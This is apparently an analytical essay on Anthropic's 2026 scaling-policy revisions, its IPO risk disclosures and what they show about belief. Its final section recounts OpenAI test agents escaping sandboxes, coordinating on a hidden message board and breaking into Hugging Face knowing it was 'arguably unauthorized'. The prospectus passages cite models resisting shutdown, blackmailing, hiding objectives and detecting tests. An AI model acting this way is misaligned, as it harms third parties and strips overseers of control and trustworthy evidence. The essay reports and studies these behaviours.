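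Anthropic's own plan for sabotage, the main misalignment danger on the list, is mostly to publish information. It also expects to meet the industry standard, but does not guarantee this because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

The policy also requires two new kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. In February, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

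Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are with safeguards in place. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model capable of dramatically accelerating research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

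An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay development or release:

1. **It has a clear lead.** Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. **Its competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

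If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. Safeguards are most likely to suffer in such a race, and Anthropic considers one likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

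### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its safeguards partly dependent on those of its competitors. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind can also take competitors' weaker safeguards into account, for example with a highly persuasive model.

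By default, OpenAI keeps its requirements and needs a competitor's release to justify relaxing them, whereas Anthropic continues and has to stop only with evidence about its competitors. But if the industry's models pose a high risk and Anthropic justifies continuing largely by comparing itself with others, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must describe the competition and what Anthropic has done to warn the public.

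All three companies now allow themselves to take competitors into account, so such a clause is weak evidence of how worried any one of them is. Anthropic's clause is more informative than the others because it replaced an explicit promise to act alone.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to develop its classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic gave three reasons why the policy could not continue unchanged:

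- **Tests gave unclear results.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to impose safeguards on everyone. Instead, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
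- **The highest safeguards were out of reach.** The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was certain to comply, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

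The first reason helps explain why thresholds did not persuade governments, but it is a weaker reason for Anthropic to stop promising to pause. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it activated the safeguards anyway. It could have kept the same rule for pauses. The argument about careful developers is stronger, but any company that considers itself more responsible than its competitors can use it without having to prove that it is more responsible.

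In October 2026, Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among his complaints about Anthropic because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. As thezvi reports, he also criticised the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements. Calvin said it contained no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

California's transparency law may have given Anthropic another reason to withdraw its promise to pause, because the state could have enforced a published promise. Anthropic withdrew it the month after the law took effect. But the law is probably not the main explanation, because Anthropic meets the law's requirements through the compliance framework and the maximum fine is small compared with the company's revenue.

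Risk Reports have had a better reception. Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted their value, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld.

### What the removal may show about belief

A company might withdraw a promise to pause because it has become less worried, because pausing has become harder to justify, or because it could never have kept the promise. Only the first reason involves a change in how dangerous it thinks AI is.

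The difference is easier to see with a simple rule. A company has reason to pause if:

Δ*p* × *H* > *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much a pause would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do and *C* is the cost of pausing. Suppose a company's leaders think the probability is 2%, value the harm at $1 trillion and expect a pause to cost $5 billion. If every developer paused and the probability halved, the expected benefit would be 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and they would pause. If only their company paused and the probability fell by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be $1 billion, and they would not. They believe the danger is 2% in both cases. (These figures are invented.)

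Anthropic's ratings of its own models count against the explanation that it removed the promise because it had lowered its estimate of the danger. In 2025 it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low", and its August report raised the rating to "low", as a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes.

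The increase is fairly good evidence of what Anthropic believed in August, because the company had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus and had little to gain from making its models sound riskier. But "low" is still reassuring, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely and that the company's monitoring would probably limit the damage from less pervasive kinds. The report acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thought, which would weaken some of its evidence.

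The ratings also describe existing models with safeguards in place, while the pause promise was mainly about more capable models that Anthropic had not yet built. The company could honestly rate the risk from current Claude models as low and still worry about later ones. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had also rated the risk very low, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

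Anthropic's wording in February 2026 does not suggest that it had become less worried either. In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or a comparable loss. In version 3.0 its examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The change may narrow the policy to worse disasters, but a company that had stopped believing in extreme dangers would be unlikely to put them at the centre of its definition.

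The timing fits well with the explanation that Anthropic removed the promise because it had become harder to keep. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research. The 2023 promise had been easy to make while such thresholds were far away. By 2026 a pause could have lost Anthropic its position in the market, and the company's large commitments to pay for computing power have made a long pause harder still. Version 3.0 also no longer includes the promise to manage the company's finances to support a pause.

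Anthropic mainly argues that pausing would do less good, since a pause by one company might not make the world safer. Its commercial interests also favored removing the promise, so readers cannot tell from the argument alone whether this reasoning or those interests mattered more to its leaders.

Anthropic's promise to pause was never fully credible, as the company partly admits. It now says that in 2023 it recognised that the safeguards for some later thresholds would probably be "difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally", and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed those safeguards. Yet it had told the British government that the policy was unilateral. The promise was credible for ASL-3, because Anthropic built the safeguards and found the cost reasonable. For higher levels, keeping the promise might have meant pausing indefinitely, and the board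 could always change the policy first.

The second explanation best accounts for Anthropic's decision to remove the promise in 2026, and the third best explains why it was so easy to remove. The evidence for the first is weak.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when a year brings progress that would otherwise have taken two, with automation responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

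The decision was close. In August Anthropic had reported that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted report that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development unless safeguards beyond ASL-3 were in place. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must carry out its own plans for security, record-keeping and alignment tests, but it does not have to stop. It would have to consider a delay if it had clear evidence of a lead over its competitors. That condition will rarely apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according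 to Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

Anthropic may tighten the policy again. In a 2 November filing, it said it was considering changes that would preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### The five questions for the pause promise

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
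|---|---|---|---|
| **Named?** | Since 2023 | Since 2023, first as autonomy and replication and later as sabotage | In 2023 only as an early idea for ASL-4, and with its own threshold since 2024 |
| **Ranked?** | No | No | Not formally, though Anthropic warns that it could make the other dangers develop very quickly |
| **Capability threshold?** | Two, with ASL-3 safeguards already in use | Yes, but Anthropic's own plan is mainly to report on it | Yes, and Anthropic says it has met it |
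| **Resources?** | Classifiers and an automated system for finding weaknesses in them | Monitoring and alignment tests | Security research and records of development work |
| **Sacrifice?** | The cost of running the safeguards | No delay required in a close race | No delay required in a close race |

The consequences of crossing a threshold changed most. Before 2026, Anthropic was supposed to stop work if it crossed one without adequate safeguards. Now crossing one often leads to more research and disclosure, which are useful but much less expensive than stopping.

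On **sacrifice**, Anthropic's account of the policy's first two and a half years mentions no pause in training, so the promise may never have been tested. The company has since postponed training its next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur. Amodei presented the training delay as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard. If the delay is voluntary, it is better evidence of concern than one required by the old policy would have been, but Anthropic can also end it at any time.

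## What Anthropic's staff and its share prospectus said in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, people at Anthropic described the dangers of AI to several audiences. Researchers gave their views in public, the company wrote a prospectus for investors who could sue over it, and Amodei published a message on the day the shares began trading. These statements spanned about ten weeks. The differences between them probably owe more to who was speaking and what each speaker risked than to changes in belief, though beliefs about AI can change in that time.

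### A resignation and a colleague's reply

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported. He had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing.

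NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested. If so, he gave up a stake in a company about to go public, and an employee who thought the danger was exaggerated would have had good reason to stay until it vested. His resignation is therefore strong evidence of what he believed, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed, since he had worked there for less than a year.

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he blamed his employer's priorities. Coxon criticised the whole industry but thought well of his colleagues' motives. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff can sincerely fear a catastrophe while competition pushes the company to keep developing AI.

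Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% and said no plan yet existed for aligning superintelligence. The second statement is more informative because it reflects badly on his own field's progress. He also made it weeks before a share sale from which Anthropic's employees stood to benefit.

### What the probability estimates refer to

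At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity as 10% to 25%. But when Amodei gave that range in a 2023 podcast interview, he was referring more broadly to a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, whether from faulty AI, misuse or conflict between countries.

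| Speaker | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, from any of several causes |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction from AI |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | None | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

These figures do not show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. Amodei's 25% covers every way things could go very badly, including extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone could be anywhere from zero to 25%. Someone who gave extinction a 12% chance might put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40%.

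The estimates are personal judgements, not the results of calculations that others could repeat, and nobody can check a 10% estimate of a unique event by waiting to see whether it happens. But they do show that two senior people at Anthropic put the chance of an extreme outcome far above the risk that most companies would tolerate from a product.

### The prospectus and its length

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June. At the end of September, Reuters saw a later draft that had about 80 pages of risk factors and 48 pages about the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That draft already contained the warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

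In the version of its prospectus that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, the risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Axios counted about 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas* reported 48 pages of risk factors in the prospectus for Uber, 42 for Spotify and 38 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

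The length of the prospectus's risk disclosures is weak evidence of fear about AI, because many of the pages cover ordinary business problems. For example, Anthropic warns that it depends on chips made in Taiwan and that its main cloud suppliers also compete with it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors in all. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

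### Who holds each belief, and how certainly

The wording is more informative than the length. The table lists five of the dangers and Anthropic's warning about insurance. The wording on test awareness comes from the September draft.

| Subject | What Anthropic wrote | Whose view it is | How certain the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Advanced AI could endanger humanity, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with great autonomy | A concern that exists even "within our organization" | Possible, under conditions |
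| Misaligned behaviour | Models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in misaligned ways | The company's | Definite about the past, possible in future |
| Self-preservation | Models could "resist shutdown", conceal information or do something like blackmail | The company's | Possible, though Anthropic has seen such behaviour |
| Awareness of tests | Models that may notice tests create "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" | The company's | Definite about the limitation, less so about the awareness |
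| AI doing safety research | Models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" | The company's | Definite about the practice, possible that misaligned models undermine it |
| Insurance | Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, even collectively | The company's | Possible |

Anthropic is most definite about past events and its current practices, and least definite about existential risk. Existential risk is also the only danger in the table that it presents as a concern some people have. Anthropic says the concern exists inside the company, but an investor cannot tell whether one researcher or the whole board shares it.

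Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out that the existential warning is also limited to AI systems that lack adequate safeguards and oversight. Anthropic presents itself as providing both, so a reader could take the warning to be mainly about its competitors. But according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also tells investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

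The warnings about tests and research are connected. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Nolan quotes the company as saying that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These models also do part of the research on this problem, so a misaligned model could weaken the methods that would otherwise expose it.

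CBS News also reports that a flaw could pass from one model to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. People would therefore have to find such a flaw in code they had mostly not written.

Anthropic tells investors that avoiding this danger would also be bad for business. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The warning is believable because it concerns the company's own strategy, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic is about to change course.

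The insurance warning is a more ordinary disclosure to shareholders that the company might have to pay for a disaster itself. Anthropic says insurers might not cover one because the harm could be too large and because they may lack the expertise to price it. Only the first reason implies anything about how bad Anthropic thinks a disaster could be.

### Why the law rewards warnings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue over a misstatement or omission under section 11 of the Securities Act don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot use this defence.

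A warning protects the company because investors cannot easily claim that it hid a danger it had described. This protection matters more in an initial public offering than in later reports. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that shields companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. Anthropic would have to rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine from court decisions under which specific warnings can defeat a claim that an optimistic forecast misled investors.

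A court decision helps explain Anthropic's choice of words. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by Alphabet's shareholders, who said the company had described a security failure as only a possible risk when it had already found one. A careful lawyer would therefore write that models "have in the past" misbehaved, not only that they might.

In the other decision, *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. If Anthropic had told investors only that it believed its safeguards were adequate, they could later have argued that it misled them by omitting that its head of alignment science had said no plan existed for superintelligence. Anthropic may have mentioned concern inside the company for this reason, or it may just have been describing its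 staff accurately.

After the public statements by Coxon and Hubinger, a lawyer would probably have wanted the prospectus to warn of extinction whatever the directors believed. The likelihood ratio for that warning is therefore close to 1, so the warning should barely change a reader's view of what the board believes.

Some legal incentives discourage disclosure. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A warning that protects Anthropic against claims by its shareholders could help such groups show that it knew about the danger. That risk makes a frank prospectus better evidence of what Anthropic believes, but only slightly, because the company had already published so many warnings that another would add little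 to the groups' case.

### Whether risk factors carry information

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) tested whether risk factors are more than legal boilerplate. It studied annual reports from the years after the SEC began requiring a risk section in 2005. It used keywords to measure how much each company wrote about different types of risk, and compared this with measures of the risks the company faced.

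Companies that faced greater risk disclosed more and gave more space to the types of risk that affected them most. The companies' market value and later share price volatility also reflected the disclosures, so investors seem to have learned something from them.

In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured the detail of risk factors instead of their length, by counting how often companies mentioned specifics such as names, places, dates and amounts. Markets reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts could better assess those companies' risks.

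These results are a reason to take Anthropic's more specific warnings seriously. On misuse, for example, the company says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, as NDTV Profit reports. The existential warning has no comparable detail.

The studies cannot show whether a warning about extinction is well founded, because they covered risks such as lawsuits and debt, which companies face often enough for researchers to compare disclosures with what happened. They also examined annual reports, which have the safe harbour that Anthropic lacked.

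### Candour or understatement

Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank. Few companies, if any, had previously suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, according to a Reuters report cited by Hindustan Times. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that the technology's abilities could outpace safety.

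thezvi reads the same document as playing the danger down "quite a lot". He notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it also understated its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

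Both readings can be right, because the document is frank for a prospectus but mild compared with what Hubinger had said the month before. The lack of a probability shows little, since the law does not require one and any figure would be hard to defend in court. Its treatment of alignment shows more. Anthropic could have told investors that nobody yet knew how to align superintelligence, since that describes the current state of research and is not a forecast. If thezvi is right that the prospectus mostly presented alignment as ordinary engineering, investors received a calmer account than the public had.

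The simplest explanation is that the prospectus had to sell shares as well as warn about their risks. Anthropic presents its listing as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* finds a similar argument in the September draft, where Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. These arguments present investment in Anthropic as a remedy for AI's dangers, so they are weak evidence of how much the company fears those dangers.

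Xataka adds that frankness can attract customers as well as protect the company in court. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that many customers choose it for its reputation for safety, so its warnings may impress a bank or insurer deciding between Anthropic and OpenAI. This marketing explanation fits the warnings about misuse and misalignment, but not Anthropic's estimate, reported by Mint, that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That estimate does not promote the company, and it shows investors that stricter enforcement could reduce sales.

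Amodei sounded much firmer when he addressed the public on 19 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise that Anthropic would train and release its models only as fast as it could be confident of their safety, whatever the commercial or political pressure. That promise does not depend on what competitors do. But thezvi understood the prospectus to say that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own and carry out the rest of its proposed pacing only jointly with the industry.

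The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can delay an unsafe model by itself and still want an agreement before it slows down in general. But Amodei did not say what would give him enough confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether he has broken his promise. He also made the promise the day after Anthropic set its share price, too late to reduce what the company raised. The same words in the October prospectus would have been a costlier signal.

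### Alphabet's warnings and OpenAI's unpublished ones

Alphabet warned shareholders about AI well before ChatGPT. In its annual report for 2018, it said that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal problems, which could damage its brands and demand for its products. The warning concerned a threat to the business, whereas its researchers at Google DeepMind would later discuss threats to humanity.

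The difference in tone is weak evidence of who was more worried. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a danger central to Anthropic's business may be less important to Alphabet's investors. The safe harbour also protects Alphabet's annual reports, so the company is under less pressure to list every risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, which includes human extinction among the severe harms to prevent, is better evidence of what its researchers believe than anything in Alphabet's risk factors.

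OpenAI also filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026. By the end of September, Altman had signalled that growing safety risks would keep the company from going ahead, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A company that files confidentially has to publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and OpenAI has not reached that stage. So nobody can yet compare OpenAI's risk factors with Anthropic's, and the lack of published risk factors is not evidence of what OpenAI believes.

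Altman's explanation also deserves some caution. Giving up a listing over safety would be a large sacrifice, but OpenAI later cut its private fundraising target, and a company that expected weak demand for its shares would have had a commercial reason to wait.

### What the share sale shows about investors

Investors could read the warnings well before they bought shares. News outlets reported the existential warning in September, and Anthropic published its full prospectus more than three weeks before the sale. It still sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it first proposed (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed the first day at just over $97, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

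A share price is weak evidence of whether investors believed the warnings about extinction, because they would have no use for money if everyone died. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone.

Suppose an investor thinks that AI will cause extinction with probability *p*. If it does not, the investor expects a share that costs *P* today to be worth *V* in a year, while the same money would earn a return of *r* elsewhere. Money is worth nothing after an extinction, so the investor should buy if:

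(1 − *p*) × *V* > (1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*) × *P*

The probability of survival, 1 − *p*, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

*V* > (1 + *r*) × *P*

An investor might expect an $83 share to be worth $100 in a year, when the same money would grow to about $87 elsewhere at 5%. (The $100 and the 5% are invented.) That investor should buy the share whether *p* is zero, 10% or 25%. Someone who took extinction very seriously might prefer to spend the money now instead of investing it, but would still have no reason to choose other shares over Anthropic's.

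A smaller disaster, such as a serious accident caused by a Claude model, would lower Anthropic's share price while other investments kept their value. Anthropic could lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the model. It warns that an accident at another AI company could also hurt its business by provoking a public backlash and strict regulation. The share price should reflect these risks, but outsiders cannot separate their effect from that of investors' expectations about revenue.

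Many buyers also had other motives. Lukas Muehlbauer, of the research firm IPOX, told The Korea Times that some investors might simply not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which invested in the private sale, supply Anthropic with computing power or chips, so they benefit when it can afford to buy more.

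The founders' sales are equally hard to interpret. They sold shares worth about $1.9 billion, only a little over 1% of their holdings, and kept a combined stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Keeping so much suggests they expect the company to do well if the world avoids a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### The five questions for the autumn statements

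Anthropic's prospectus named all the main dangers, including misuse, misaligned models, economic disruption and the concentration of power. This is weak evidence that the company believes in these dangers, because the law encourages companies to name them. Hubinger and Coxon were under no legal pressure to speak, so their warnings are stronger evidence of what they believe.

The first risk factor in the prospectus is about misaligned behaviour, though the prospectus does not formally rank the dangers. SEC rules do not require companies to list risks in order of importance, but many put the most serious first. Misaligned behaviour was also the danger that investors were most likely to ask about in October, since Anthropic's models had recently entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic could therefore have put it first out of genuine concern, caution about lawsuits, or both.

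None of the autumn statements set a new capability threshold. Anthropic's thresholds are still in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The description of release decisions as judgement calls gives investors little idea of what would make the company hold a model back.

The evidence on **resources** is more useful. In the September draft, Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says it must divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff, but it gives no amount. Earlier that month, according to Hindustan Times, it said safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

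The 6% is a share of research computing, so it excludes the computing power Anthropic uses to serve customers. If research used half of the company's computing power, for example, safety would have received 3% of the total. The figure also covers only one week, which may not be typical, and it depends on which projects Anthropic counts as safety work. Some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, so the figure could understate the company's effort.

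Anthropic's 6% is not comparable with the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, because OpenAI's figure referred to the capacity it had secured by that July. Still, 6% is hard to reconcile with the view that misalignment is Anthropic's most urgent problem, unless the company thinks that more computing power would not help much. If Anthropic published the figure every quarter, using a fixed definition, outsiders could see whether safety's share grew as the warnings became more serious.

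Anthropic mentions a $200 million commitment to study, with governments, AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The commitment suggests some concern, but the research doesn't require Anthropic to automate fewer jobs.

The clearest sacrifice in the prospectus concerns misuse by governments. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors the dispute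 could harm its reputation and drive away customers however it ends. The refusal is much stronger evidence that Anthropic worries about government misuse than the existential warning is that it worries about extinction, because the company kept refusing after it lost business and while it prepared to sell shares.

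## How the companies' statements changed after their agents entered outside systems in 2026

By October 2026, when Anthropic warned investors about misaligned behaviour, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' computer systems, and Google had confirmed an incident of its own. OpenAI's case is the most useful for judging belief, because the company published its views on risk shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face and published much more afterwards. If the attack changed what OpenAI's leaders believed, they should have started to name different dangers, rank them differently or spend more on addressing them. But the attack also brought a lawsuit, political pressure and bad publicity, any of which could have led the company to make similar statements even if its leaders' beliefs had not changed.

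### What happened and who disclosed it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents got out of their isolated test environments, searched other companies' systems for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

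OpenAI quickly disclosed its part in the break-in, but it could not have kept the break-in itself secret because the victim had already announced it. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI could have found the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that discovery was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

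The other companies took longer to tell the public:

| Company | When it happened | When the public learned of it | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 11 July 2026 | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion |
| Anthropic | During tests going back to April | 30 July | OpenAI had disclosed its incident |
| Meta | Months before disclosure | Early August | OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs |
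| Google | May | September | A press report, which Google then confirmed |

Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, in its case by an independent company testing its model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office.

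A company may disclose an incident late because it took months to discover what its models had done, or because it knew and kept quiet. Only keeping quiet reflects badly on its candour, but slow discovery is evidence about its beliefs, since a company that seriously expected its models to escape would probably have watched them more closely. Google looks the least candid, because it confirmed its incident only after journalists had reported it.

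OpenAI's disclosure also made it harder for its competitors to stay silent. Few outsiders would have thought to ask before July whether a model had attacked a third party during testing. Once OpenAI had published, a company that found such a case in its records had good reason to announce it before a victim or a reporter did. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so it is weaker evidence of openness than if Anthropic had published it in June.

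### Which category the attack belonged to

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and no customer asked them to, so the attack was not misuse. Under the definitions in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, it was a mistake if the agents did not know they were doing harm, and misalignment if they did. Their recorded reasoning points to misalignment. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on to get the solution.

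The safety frameworks in force that July fit the attack less well:

| Document | Closest category | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity, with "undermining safeguards" as a research category | Only the Critical level required safeguards throughout development, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model there |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control, and cyberattacks | OpenAI wrote it to explain how it meets the law |
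| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets | The policy is about making a later catastrophe more likely, and Anthropic's own plan is mostly to report |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Stealth and situational awareness | The threshold measures what one model can do |

The first row shows a serious gap in OpenAI's rules for the High level. Those rules mainly concerned release, but the attack came from a model that OpenAI was never going to release, during a test in which it had weakened the safeguards to see what the model could do.

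All of these categories also have trouble with the number of agents involved. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. Suppose each agent had a 0.1% chance of finding a particular security flaw. (The 0.1% is invented.) The probability that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

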